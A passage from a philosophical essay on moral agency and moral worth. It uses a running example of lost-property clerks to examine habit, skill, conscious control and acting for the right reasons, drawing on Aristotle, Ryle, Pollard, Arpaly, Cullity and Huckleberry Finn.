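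C refuses dangerous claims when the supervisor is watching and hands over the wallets in ordinary cases, so he can evidently tell which claims are dangerous, and he can refuse them. By Fischer and Ravizza's standard, he probably has guidance control when he gives a stalker the wallet with nobody watching. This seems right. We would blame him more than a colleague who had not noticed the danger, and having nobody there to make him behave would be a poor excuse.

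But C does not act for a moral reason in these cases, even when he refuses. The supervisor's presence has no bearing on whether the claimant will hurt the owner, so it is not a moral reason to refuse him. The seven unsupervised claims were just as dangerous. C responds to the prospect of a reprimand, and he is therefore accountable.

A more charitable explanation of C's record is that perhaps he daydreams when he is alone, and when a supervisor's presence makes him pay attention, he refuses because the claimant is dangerous. We could test this by giving him a supervisor who wants every wallet handed over as quickly as possible. If C still refuses the stalker, the first supervisor was only keeping him alert, but if he hands over the wallet, he was trying to please whoever was watching.

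The imaginary interview has a weakness too, because the interviewer supplies the reasons. A clerk might answer well when asked about stalkers, yet never think of them at the counter. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* raises a related problem from research on autism. In one study, autistic participants did as well as control groups on explicit questions about what would have happened if some event had not occurred. But only 44% of the autistic participants who passed these questions also passed a test that required them to work out someone's false belief for themselves, compared with 76% of the control group. The paper argues that an autistic person might therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be responsible for some actions. A test about a puppet and a hidden ball is weak evidence for that claim, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that autistic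 people are not accountable. The general worry does not depend on this study, because recognising a reason when someone points it out is easier than noticing it unprompted, as the clerk must.

### Whether the agent must be conscious of the reasons

The clerk may be thinking about lunch when he reaches for a wallet. Schlosser considers whether such automatic action threatens responsibility, given the psychological evidence that it is common. He thinks that to be responsible for an action, a person must be able to control it consciously at the time, but need not actually do so. In his example, a driver with a bad habit of not indicating pulls out to overtake and causes an accident. She did not consciously control whether she indicated, but she could have, so she may be fully responsible. A driver with a good habit may be equally responsible for indicating.

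Schlosser also requires that an agent be able to respond to reasons *as reasons*, understanding that they count in favour of what she does. It is not enough that they trigger the right behaviour. Suppose clerk A had disliked men with loud voices, and eight of the ten dangerous claimants happened to be loud. His record would be just as good, but he would not have been responding to the danger. Rowlands, who thinks an animal's sympathy can be a moral reason, would probably find this requirement too demanding for the weaker sense of moral agency. The requirement is more plausible for accountability, since we expect an accountable person to understand our complaint.

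Responding to reasons does not require any particular feeling. Semler distinguishes *access consciousness*, in which information is available for uses such as memory and reasoning, from *phenomenal consciousness*, in which there is something it is like to be in a certain state. If the police warn the clerk about a stalker in the morning, the warning has to be available to him when the man arrives in the afternoon. Semler accepts that moral agency requires access consciousness. But the clerk could take the warning as a reason and act on it without feeling any dread, and Semler concludes that reasons-responsiveness does not require phenomenal consciousness. Someone might object that a being who had never felt anything would not really care whether the owner came to harm. That may be true, but the objection is about caring rather than responsiveness to reasons, and a person can refuse a stalker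 on principle on a day when she feels little for anyone.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also denies that moral agents must be conscious. He defines a moral agent as one that can respond adequately to moral reasons and is generally responsible for its actions, and he develops the argument that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Critics reply that we do know that other human beings are conscious, so Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans. Even the restricted argument may show only that we do not check for consciousness before calling something a moral agent, just as people recognised gold long before they knew its atomic number.

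The clerk is conscious in both senses, so he only has to meet Schlosser's more modest condition. He can meet it even if he thinks about lunch during all 990 ordinary claims, as long as he can turn his attention to the counter when a man asks whether there is an address in the wallet.

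## Habit, skill and trained virtue

Whether the lost-property clerk looks up when a man asks about an address probably depends on how his years at the counter have trained him. Practice may have given him the habit of noticing odd questions, or the habit of no longer listening once a description fits. Many philosophers think that good people do most of their good deeds out of habit, so they need to explain how practice could produce the more attentive kind.

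### How practice could make someone good

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that intellectual virtues come mainly from teaching and moral virtues from habit. We become just by doing just acts, as builders learn by building and harpists by playing. Commentators call this process habituation. Aristotle never gives a full account of it, so they have to reconstruct it from scattered remarks (Sanderse 2023).

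One of these remarks answers an obvious objection. If someone must do just acts to become just, she seems to need the virtue before she can acquire it. Aristotle replies that a person can do a just act without acting justly. People can write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because someone is dictating it, without knowing any grammar. Similarly, a trainee clerk can return a wallet, as a just person would, because her manager is standing next to her and telling her to. According to Aristotle (II.4), she acts justly only if she meets three conditions:

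1. She knows what she is doing.
2. She chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. Her choice comes from a firm and stable character.

The original clerk knows that he is returning a wallet to someone who seems to own it, so he probably meets the first condition. His long record is some evidence that he meets the third, though he might be scrupulous at work and still keep a wallet he found on the train. The second condition is harder for him to meet. Rusch (2023) argues that virtuous people value virtuous activity itself, not only its separate benefits to them. A clerk who would have been equally happy in an office that kept the wallets does not value returning them in this way, however many he has returned.

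Aristotle is unclear about whether such a choice requires deliberation at the time. In Book III he says that what we do on the spur of the moment is voluntary but not chosen. Later in the book, he says that someone who stays calm in a sudden alarm seems braver than someone who saw the danger coming, because her response owes more to her character and less to preparation. The later remark gives more support for crediting the clerk's conduct to character, since the clerk has no time to prepare for each person in the queue.

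Repetition alone would not get the trainee to choose the act for its own sake. Myles Burnyeat suggested in 1980 that practice leads a learner to choose this way partly by changing what she enjoys. The trainee might return her first wallets because she has to, see how relieved people are, and gradually come to like getting things back to their owners. Curzer (2023) likewise thinks habituation trains perception, passion, desire and choice as well as action. He compares virtue to a complex skill such as cabinet-making and warns against comparing it to a simple one such as hammering. He also denies that slipping into a routine without thinking counts as habituation. Colin came to count banknotes aloud in this unthinking way, and the original clerk may have come to follow the procedure in the same way.

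Good feelings are not enough for virtue either. Full virtue requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. In Book VI, chapter 13, Aristotle contrasts this with natural virtue, the kindness or courage that some people seem to have from birth and that children and animals can have too. He compares someone with natural virtue but no understanding to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. For example, a soft-hearted clerk might give a wallet to an impostor because the impostor was crying.

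But children form habits long before they can have practical wisdom. In a 1963 essay, the British philosopher of education R. S. Peters called this the paradox of moral education. Peters wanted people to grow up to act rationally and with some spontaneity. He also accepted that small children cannot yet grasp the reasons for much of what they must do, and that their early habits affect whether they ever will. He concluded that they have to enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition".

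Peters thought the paradox could be resolved because a habit need not stop anyone from thinking. A father who makes his daughter return a toy can mention that the other child will miss it. She may not understand this at first, but she can make sense of it later. If he merely slaps her, she may learn only to avoid slaps. At four, she might return toys equally reliably either way.

### Routine and skill

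In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle sharply distinguishes habits from what he calls intelligent capacities. When someone acts from mere habit, each performance is a copy of the ones before, but when she exercises an intelligent capacity, she is still learning, and each performance can differ a little because of how the last one went. Ryle thinks drill produces habits and training produces intelligent capacities. A recruit can learn by drill to put his rifle on his shoulder, but he needs training to shoot well or read a map. Ryle also describes a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. The mountaineer need not plan his steps in words, but he tests his footing and is ready for an emergency.

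Julia Annas uses a similar contrast in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) to defend Aristotle's comparison of virtue with skill. Someone who drives the same way to work every day soon does it as a routine, without thinking. A good pianist also plays without thinking about each note, but practice has made her more responsive to the music. Annas thinks people learning such a skill need to understand what they are copying, do it for themselves and try to improve. She thinks virtue develops the same way.

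Of the three clerks who each handled a thousand claims, A refused eight of the ten dangerous claimants and seems to have something like a skill, while B refused none of them and seems to have a routine.

Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), introducing a journal issue on habitual action, object that Ryle distinguishes too sharply between habit and skill. People pick up coffee cups out of habit, but they adjust their grip and reach each time. Someone who normally types her password with two hands can usually do it with one. Bermúdez and Felletti add that "automatic" can mean unintentional, inflexible or uncontrolled, among other things, and that each of these comes in degrees and can occur without the others.

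This is a fair criticism of Ryle, but it does little to show that clerk B is a moral agent. His hand may adjust perfectly to the size of every wallet, and he may still give one to a stalker, because he adapts how he hands over a wallet but not whether he does so.

Christos Douskos, whose proposal Bermúdez and Felletti find promising, distinguishes habit from skill differently. He thinks both are automatic, but a habit makes us respond to a familiar situation in a well-practised way, whereas a skill lets us respond in whatever way serves our goals. We therefore need to pay attention when we use a skill, whereas habit tends to make our attention wander. This fits the clerk's case well, since he may think about lunch *because* he is good at his routine.

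Skill cannot be the whole of virtue, however. A thief who watches a traveller drop her wallet and then describes it perfectly to claim it is also attentive, adaptable and keen to improve. Aristotle points out (VI.5) that a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better than one who makes it by accident, whereas a person who does wrong on purpose is worse. If A handed a wallet to a stalker for fun, his usual skill at spotting stalkers would not excuse him. The comparison with skill explains how someone can act from habit and still be alert, but virtue also requires caring about the right things, which is Aristotle's second condition.

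### Where the agent's control lies

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant denies that virtue could be a habit in the ordinary sense, which he describes as a uniformity in action that frequent repetition has made necessary. He argues that if virtue were such a habit, people would lose the freedom with which they adopt their principles. So anyone who thinks the clerk can be honest out of habit has to explain how the clerk stays in control.

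*Habits in action* (Pollard, 2002) starts from ordinary judgements about responsibility. We do not blame a man for jerking his knee when a doctor taps it. But if he drives off the ferry at Calais and keeps to the left, he cannot excuse himself by calling it a habit, because he could have done something about it. If someone really can do nothing about a behaviour, Pollard treats it as a compulsion. For other habits, he thinks control means being ready to intervene, for good reason, if something goes wrong. A shepherd watching a quiet flock may do nothing all afternoon, but he would go after a sheep that strayed. Pollard also uses Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill at just the speed he wants. The car is under his guidance even if he never touches the brake, because he would intervene if he needed to.

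Fischer and Ravizza deny that responsibility requires the power to change course. In their driving-lesson version of the Jones and Black story, Sally steers her car to the right, but if she had not, her instructor would have done so with a second set of controls. Pollard replies that Sally cannot steer carefully without being ready to correct the car, so readiness to intervene is already part of how she steers. He also argues that such examples do not concern habits, since having someone poised to take over is not a normal circumstance. This second reply is weaker, because the clerk would still be acting out of habit on an ordinary day even if a hidden Black were ready to manipulate the clerk's brain. The first reply is good, and it brings Pollard closer to Fischer and Ravizza than he suggests.

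Even if the clerk controls what he does, he may not be doing it for a reason. In his thesis, Pollard concludes that people often act rationally out of habit without acting for reasons. This would allow the clerk to be accountable but would not show that he acts for moral reasons. In *Can Virtuous Actions be Both Habitual and Rational?*, Pollard (2003) suggests instead that habitual acts can be done for reasons if reasons lie much further outside the agent's mind than philosophers usually suppose. Perhaps the clerk's reason is that the wallet is hers, whether or not he thinks about it. But B's behaviour usually matches that fact too, and the question is whether the fact helps explain why the clerk acts.

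Some psychological research seems to make the problem worse. In *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, Badhwar describes critics who argue that situational features often trigger automatic processes that bypass people's control, so few people have genuine virtues. The philosopher Nancy Snow uses the same kind of research to defend habitual virtue, drawing on *goal-dependent automaticity*. When someone repeatedly pursues a goal in a certain kind of situation, the situation can come to activate the goal without her noticing. A clerk who has long wanted people to get their things back might start looking for a wallet as soon as he sees a worried face. For Snow, he has control because the goal is his own and directs what he does, even though he isn't thinking about it.

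The account is plausible, but some of the evidence behind it is shaky. In one experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, students who had found words such as "win" and "succeed" in a puzzle did better at later puzzles, supposedly because the words had activated a goal. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) tried twice to reproduce such an effect and failed. Snow's idea does not depend on this experiment, since a goal someone has pursued for years may well have more influence than a word in a puzzle. Still, it is hard to show that an unconscious goal influenced what someone did on a particular occasion.

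Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, raise this worry about attempts to explain habitual action by unconscious mental states. They add that a mental state can cause someone's behaviour without being the reason they acted. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be free of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that he could let go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes him to let go, but he does not do it in order to be free of the weight.

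Kalis and Ometto draw their own view from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), on which someone acts intentionally if she knows, without observing herself, what she is doing and why. A woman who leans on a doorbell by accident doesn't know she is ringing it, so she cannot say why she is. A cook who reaches for an onion can say at once that she is making risotto, even if she didn't think about it first. Kalis and Ometto call this practical knowledge. It lasts as long as the action does, and on their view it is how an agent guides a habitual act. Lieke Asma defends a similar account of habitual virtue. She locates the agent's reasons in the structure of the action itself, not in his unconscious mind or some fact beyond his awareness. The clerk, for example, hands over a wallet *in order to* get it back to its owner.

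This account can accommodate the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right. They were wrong about what had made that pair seem best, but they knew they were choosing the pair they thought best. The account also allows that people sometimes act out of habit and not for a reason. Kalis and Ometto mention a group of Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched off in perfect formation. On this account, if the soldiers could not have said why they were marching like that, they were not doing it for a reason.

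However, practical knowledge does not guarantee much control. Walter, the clerk who approved of the procedure years ago and can no longer reconsider it, can say exactly what he is doing and why as he gives a wallet to a member of the gang. Kalis and Ometto also leave no room for people to be mistaken about the means and ends of their own actions. Yet Fromm's stingy man seems mistaken about his end, since he sincerely thinks he is refusing a loan for his relative's good.

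In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) argues that people control their habitual actions through their attitude to the habit as a whole. In his example, Sarah meets an author at a party and admits that she has read his book. He asks about a chapter she disliked. The truth will hurt him and will not improve the book, and she sees no reason to tell it. She thinks "I'm no liar" and tells him anyway, as tactfully as she can. Owens says that she chooses to tell the truth without judging that she ought to. In his view she is still free, even if she has never judged that truthfulness is a virtue, because she would not have let the habit settle the matter if she had judged that it was not one.

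Owens contrasts habits with policies. If a man runs every morning to live longer, and then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure, it makes no sense for him to continue as a matter of policy. But someone can get into the habit of a daily walk by going out one day for the sunshine and the next to escape a family row. No single reason supports the habit, so it can survive when none of the original reasons applies. Sarah might think that the author deserves an honest answer, in which case she sees something good in being honest with him and her case is less unusual than Owens suggests.

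Owens accepts that a truthful person should stop and deliberate when the truth would have grave consequences, as when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding. But she must first notice those consequences, and believing that truthfulness is a good habit will not alert her to them. A clerk who rightly believes that returning lost property is a good habit may still give a woman's wallet to the ex-boyfriend who is stalking her. The readiness to intervene that Pollard describes seems more important for accountability, because it concerns what the clerk would do about the stalker's claim to the wallet. Practical knowledge does more to explain how the clerk can act for a moral reason without deliberating.

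Some philosophers think that acting automatically is part of being virtuous. *On Automaticity as a Constituent of Virtue* (2015) attributes this view to Pollard and defends a qualified version of it. Ruth's honesty is consistent with this view even though she thinks over every claim, because she thinks about whether the claimant owns the wallet and never about whether to steal it. We would trust her less if she had to argue herself out of stealing each morning. Owens likewise says that a truthful person does not seriously consider lying to get promoted. So virtue may require that certain questions never come up, but still allow any amount of thought about others.

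### Lever presses and stale popcorn

In 1899, William James guessed that at least 99% of what we do is "purely automatic and habitual". Amanda Rebar and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by sending 105 people in Britain and Australia six messages a day for a week, asking what they were doing and whether they were doing it out of habit or on purpose. They distinguished between starting an action out of habit and carrying it out habitually. For example, someone might decide for once to cycle to work, and then pedal without thinking. By this measure, people started 65% of their actions out of habit and carried out 88% of them habitually.

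Participants also intended 76% of what they were doing, and nearly half of their actions were both intentional and triggered by habit. This supports the philosophers who deny that habit and intention exclude each other. But these are self-reports, and people may not know what triggers their habits. It is also hard to tell whether a habit or an intention causes an action when both favor it.

Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions with a test called *outcome devaluation*. They train an animal or a person to do something for a reward, make the reward unattractive, and see whether the behaviour continues. In a study by Christopher Adams (1982), rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets, some of them 100 times and others 500. Adams then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, to put them off the pellets. When he gave the rats the lever again, he withheld the pellets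 so that they could not learn anything new from the results of pressing. Among the rats trained with 100 rewarded presses, those that no longer wanted the pellets pressed less than those that still did, but among the rats trained with 500, both groups pressed about the same amount.

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found something similar in people, who pressed buttons to earn chocolates and corn chips and then ate one of these foods until they were tired of it. They pressed less for that food after one day of training but kept pressing after three. However, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less sensitive to an outcome's value. Psychologists have therefore found such habits harder to produce in people than the rat studies might suggest.

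David Neal and colleagues (2011) studied an existing habit, eating popcorn at the cinema. They gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn and measured how much each person ate. People who did not usually eat popcorn at the cinema ate much less if it was stale. People with a strong habit ate about the same amount whether it was fresh or stale, although they did not like the stale popcorn. When the researchers ran the test in a campus meeting room with music videos, even people with the habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. The same happened in a cinema when they had to eat with their non-dominant hand.

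The popcorn result is good evidence that a familiar setting can keep people doing something after they have stopped seeing any good in it. It also suggests that they can regain control, since changing rooms or using the other hand was enough. A lost-property office might try this by occasionally moving the wallets to another shelf. But the result does not show that moral habits would persist in the same way. Eating stale popcorn hurts nobody, so people may not have bothered to stop, and few of them had formed the habit by thinking about reasons for it.

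Outcome devaluation also has a different meaning for moral habits. The popcorn eaters kept eating when it stopped being pleasant, which we think was silly. If an honest clerk kept returning wallets after grateful owners stopped tipping him, we would think better of him, because we want moral habits not to depend on personal reward. To test whether a moral habit is blind, an experimenter would have to remove the *moral* point of the act and keep everything else the same.

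For instance, a manager could tell new and experienced clerks in the morning that the owner of a wallet has asked them not to give it to her ex-husband. In the afternoon, an actor playing the ex-husband could come to the counter and describe the wallet perfectly. If all the clerks remembered the instruction when asked later, but the experienced ones had handed over the wallet much more often, that would be some evidence that their honesty had become a habit like eating popcorn. If the experienced clerks handed it over less often, practice would seem to have made them more skilled.

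### Habits that harden

The same habit might also pass such a test in a clerk's third year and fail it in his twentieth. In an article that PsyPost summarises, Bernacer and Murillo call a habit good if acquiring it gives someone better control over what she does, and bad if it makes her rigid and blurs her goal. By this measure, a good habit could become bad even if the person's behaviour on ordinary days stayed the same.

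In *Habitual Ethics?*, Delacroix (2022) thinks habits guide much of our moral conduct and normally support deliberation, but her main concern is that they can become rigid. She particularly worries that technologies that use data to shape our habits could leave us less able to change them.

*Comment on Sylvie Delacroix Habitual Ethics?*, a contribution to a symposium on the book, retells her example of a pharmacist and a doctor who took part in Nazi atrocities and felt sick at what they saw. Delacroix attributes their revulsion to the habits of their earlier lives, which were better than their convictions. One of the perpetrators she quotes used repetition to get rid of the response that should have stopped him. He wrote that being unable to stand the sight of dead people was a weakness, and that the best way to overcome it was to look at them more often, until it became a habit.

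*Comment on Sylvie Delacroix Habitual Ethics?* objects that we need to use reason to decide which habits to keep. In its example, Jim grew up among racists and later rejected their views. When he meets an injured woman from another ethnic group, he still has to overcome an urge to run away in order to help her. This is a good objection to anyone who would rely on habit alone, but it does not show that we must reason independently of all our habits. In his foreword to Delacroix's book, Simon Blackburn suggests that we can question some habits while relying on others, just as we test some beliefs while taking others for granted. Jim's habit of paying attention to people in pain could help him distrust his habit of avoiding strangers.

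An earlier article, Delacroix's *Habitual Sophia?* (2018), describes "teleological plasticity", a kind of flexibility that professionals need and tennis players do not. A tennis player adapts to the wind and to her opponent, but a professional must also be willing to question the goals behind her habits, because what she should be trying to achieve depends partly on the person in front of her. A lost-property clerk might become excellent at matching wallets to descriptions and forget that the point was to help whoever had lost one. If a man then asks whether his ex-girlfriend's new address is in her wallet, the clerk may notice only that the wallet is someone's property and that the description is correct.

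This kind of hardening is a problem for Pollard's account of control. After twenty years, the clerk might still be willing to intervene if he noticed anything wrong, and he might sincerely say so. But if he now hears the question about the address as small talk, his willingness does not protect the woman. On his first day, when he did not yet know which questions were normal, he might have asked the man why he wanted to know.

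## Doing right because others do it or say so

A clerk on his first day mostly does what his colleagues do or tell him to do. If he returns a wallet for that reason, he does the right thing, but it is not obvious how much credit he deserves, which is the moral worth of his act. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, distinguishes moral worth from rightness by imagining two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. They do not deserve the same praise, even though their donations may be equally good things to do.

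### Two honest shopkeepers

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. He does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant accepts that the shopkeeper acts rightly but denies that his honesty has moral worth.

Arpaly thinks the trouble with the shopkeeper's profit motive is that it has nothing to do with what makes it right to charge fair prices, not that he would cheat if cheating paid. Even if some invisible hand made sure that honesty always paid, so that he never cheated anyone, it would still seem an accident that he acted well. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal. That reader has picked an excellent novel, but for a reason that is of no interest to a critic.

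A shopkeeper might charge fair prices because every other shop on his street does. Unlike Kant's shopkeeper, he isn't thinking of his profits, and he may be more reliable if the street has been honest for generations. By Arpaly's reasoning, he still earns no credit, because what the other shops do has as little to do with why it is wrong to overcharge a child as profit does. If the whole street began to overcharge tourists, he would too.

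But people who say "because everyone does" do not always mean this. A shopkeeper might think that so many decent neighbours are unlikely to be wrong about what is fair, and trust their judgement. Or he might say it because it is the easiest answer, even though he really dislikes overcharging because he pictures the child going home without her change. We could learn which is true by watching what he does if his neighbours start cheating tourists. If he had only copied them, he would cheat tourists too. If he had trusted their judgement, he might ask what had changed, and if he cared about the child, he would probably care about the tourists as well.

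Both shopkeepers may still be accountable, since we would blame either of them for cheating the child. They earn no credit because neither acts for a moral reason when he charges a fair price.

Conformity can affect blame as well as praise. Arpaly imagines that Jeanne is very rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne comes from a place where people say "shut up" all the time, and has never met anyone who minds, the hurt she causes is accidental and we should not blame her. She is excused because she doesn't know her words are hurtful, not because she talks like everyone else at home. If she saw Joseph's face fall and carried on because people at home talk that way, she would be ignoring a reason to stop.

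### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Arpaly holds that someone deserves praise for a right act if she does it for the reasons that make it right. She need not know that these are the reasons, or even that the act is right. Julia Markovits defends a similar view in "Acting for the Right Reasons" (2010), arguing that an act has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that justify the act.

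The test case is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Everyone Huck knows believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner, and he never doubts it. His conscience torments him, and when he can't find an excuse not to turn Jim in, he resolves to turn him in. But when he gets the chance, he cannot do it, so he decides that he is too weak to be good and may as well stay bad.

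Jonathan Bennett introduced the case to philosophers in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves no moral praise if his sympathy is only squeamishness, or something like our weakness for animals with big eyes. But she also offers another reading. Huck and Jim share a language and the same superstitions, and as they travel together Huck comes to see Jim as a person like himself. He even surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which would make no sense if he saw Jim as property. On this reading, Huck cannot betray Jim because Jim is a person, and although Huck does not know it, this is also why he should not betray him.

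Huck's conscience is the conformist part of him, since he accepted its judgment because everybody said it was right. If Arpaly is right, Huck deserves credit for an act that he reflected on and condemned. The lost-property clerk's failure to reflect then doesn't rule out moral worth, provided that the clerk acts from an unspoken concern for the owner.

We have much better evidence about Huck, though, because his concern for Jim makes him act against everything he was taught, while the clerk's concern, if he has any, leads him to do exactly what the office tells him.

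Arpaly thinks the frequency and predictability of an act add nothing to its moral worth, although they may be signs of a deep concern that does. She describes Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. His record is to his credit if it shows devotion to his students, but not particularly if he follows his work ethic so blindly that he would have been just as punctual managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. She also says that a soldier's "merely well-drilled actions" do not express courage, however dependably he defends the city.

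The depth of the concern matters because she thinks people can act for the right reasons and still deserve little praise. She supposes that Joseph Goebbels, who complained in his diaries of attacks of compassion, once let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany because he was too tired to resist one. Even if he acted for the same reason as Huck, he would deserve little praise, because he usually overcame such feelings easily. Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to override his conscience even when he is wide awake.

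In *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007), Robert Pippin objects that Arpaly confuses responding to reasons without knowing it with having an incomplete and provisional commitment to a principle. Huck may have begun to commit himself to treating Jim as an equal without yet seeing how much of what he was taught he will have to give up. His apology fits this description quite well. If Pippin is right, Huck is a weaker example of unprincipled goodness, but not necessarily less praiseworthy. The objection might even strengthen the case for the clerk's moral agency, since someone who has returned wallets for years may be partly committed to a principle about other people's property without ever having stated it.

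### Caring about what is right

Other philosophers think that a person earns moral credit only if she acts with rightness itself in mind. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's concern to do what is right and her knowledge that the act is right both motivate it. Johnson King's view is less demanding. Arridge (2025) explains in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology* that it requires the agent to have the thought that the act is right, but this thought may be only a suspicion that it might be.

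These views are also meant to exclude acts that are right only by accident. Barbara Herman argued that if people care whether their actions are right, it is no accident when they act rightly. By contrast, the soft-hearted clerk who gives a wallet to a crying impostor wants only to comfort whoever is at the counter. If he also cared about doing the right thing, he would check whose wallet it was.

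Arpaly can reply that the soft-hearted clerk is not responding to all the reasons, since one of them is that the wallet belongs to somebody. She also argues that caring about rightness can leave just as much to chance. Ron, an extremist, believes that killing people is generally acceptable but that killing Jews is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. So he does the right thing, but for a morally irrelevant reason. This is a problem for anyone who thinks it is enough to want to do right and be correct about what is right. Sliwa could say that Ron does not *know* that killing Tamara would be wrong, because he reached a true belief from a false principle. But this does not help with Huck, who thinks he is doing wrong. If moral worth requires knowledge of rightness, Huck's act has no moral worth, and many readers will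 find that harder to accept than the verdict on Ron. *One Desire Too Many* goes further and contends that the argument from accidents gives no reason to require a desire for rightness as such.

Moral credit may not depend on a single motive. In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) examine wrong acts and conclude that more than one kind of motivation can affect an act's moral worth. Cunningham proposes instead that people deserve credit when they know how to respond to the reasons that make an act right. A clerk can know how to match wallets to descriptions without knowing how to respond to those reasons.

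### Doing good without a word or a second thought

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan comes to corrupt Eve but finds her so innocent and beautiful that for a while he stands "stupidly good". Cullity, in *Stupid Goodness*, takes this as a model of responding to reasons without being able to say what they are. As everyday examples, he notes that most people can recognise a friend's face much better than they can describe it, and that a tactful guest may know what to say to end an awkward silence without knowing why it works.

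Cullity sets three conditions for responding to a reason. The agent must be sensitive to the fact that gives the reason. This sensitivity must make the situation seem to her to call for a certain response, even if she does not believe that it does. That impression must then guide what she does, so that she would adjust her behaviour to make sure she responds in that way. Huck meets these conditions because Jim's plight seems to him to call for help, even while he believes he ought not to give it. The clerk meets them if the owner's loss strikes him as a reason to hand over her wallet. If only the matching description strikes him as a reason, he is sensitive to a sign of ownership but not to why ownership matters.

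Cullity still thinks we should try to put our reasons into words, partly because we owe them to other people. Suppose you have to block a neighbour's driveway in an emergency. You give her notice, apologise and offer to compensate her, but you never think to tell her why. Even if your reason was excellent, you have failed to respect her. A clerk who gave away a traveller's wallet fails her in the same way if he shrugs when she asks why. He does not fail her if he struggles to explain himself and does it badly, because Cullity thinks respect requires only that he try.

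People who learned their honesty from others might worry that they were just lucky. Markovits points out that a good motive can itself be a lucky accident, but thinks the person who has it can still be praiseworthy. Cullity thinks such a person may be admirable, but not praiseworthy. If his position covered everyone who happened to grow up among decent people, it would leave very little to praise.

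Both Cullity and Arridge discuss Margot, who rescued Jews from the Nazis. She took in strangers, worked with the resistance and slept with a Gestapo officer to get information. She said afterwards that she had not thought about what to do and had made no choice. Cullity sees a "particularly pure form of goodness" in rescuers who could hardly explain themselves, because their attention was on the people who needed help.

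Arridge goes further and argues that the spontaneity of such acts adds to their moral worth. Like Annas, he compares virtue to a skill. He thinks that people deliberate only when they are unsure what to do, and that a fully expert agent would never be unsure. In his view, the most creditworthy acts are those such an agent would perform, so they must be spontaneous and responsive to reasons. He imagines Aled and Bryony, each standing beside a pond in which their partner and a stranger are drowning. Each can save only one person. Aled weighs the pros and cons before saving his partner, while Bryony immediately jumps in and saves hers. Both do what they should, but Aled's partner might be hurt to learn that he had to work out whom to save.

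This is convincing about partners, but Arridge makes the same claim about every moral decision, including very complex ones. He accepts that nobody is expert enough never to deliberate, and that non-experts often should. His main evidence that even hard cases can call for spontaneity comes from rescuers like Margot. But the researchers who interviewed them chose people who had done something good, so the sample leaves out those who acted just as quickly and got it wrong. Arridge admits that Margot would deserve less credit if she had been a reckless gambler who got lucky.

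The clerk is certainly spontaneous, but on Arridge's view this counts in his favour only if he is responding to the right reasons. The main accounts agree about a clerk who has no reason beyond the practice itself, but differ about one who has an unspoken concern for the owner.

| | "That's how we do it" is his whole reason | Concern for the owner moves him, but he has never put it into words |
|---|---|---|
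| Arpaly | No credit | Credit, and more of it the deeper his concern |
| Sliwa, *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* | No credit | Credit only if he also knows that it is right and acts from a concern to do right |
| Johnson King | No credit | Credit only if he is also trying to do what is right |
| Cullity | He does not respond to the moral reason | He responds well, but should try to explain himself if a traveller asks |
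| Arridge | No credit, however quick he is | Credit, and more of it because he does not need to deliberate |

### Taking someone's word for it

Sparrow's Adam let an app decide whether doctors should keep treating his father. He accepted a moral verdict from a source he trusted, rather than copying what others did. This is moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim on someone else's word without understanding why it is true.

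In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology", Alison Hills (2009) gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says that Eleanor does not understand why. Moral understanding for Hills, as Sliwa summarises the view in "Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong", is a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions.

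Suppose a trainee at the lost-property office asks Ruth whether he should give a woman's wallet to her husband, who can describe it perfectly. Ruth says no, and he refuses. If the woman's sister or boss comes in an hour later, he will have to ask again, because he does not know what was wrong with the husband's claim. Someone who understood that the owner might not want her family to have the wallet could work out the other cases for himself.

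Sliwa thinks Hills describes moral understanding too narrowly and cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to it. A clerk whose own partner used to go through her bag might see at once why the husband should not have the wallet, even if she explained it badly. Sliwa therefore defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. Eleanor and the trainee still lack some of this ability, since each had to ask.

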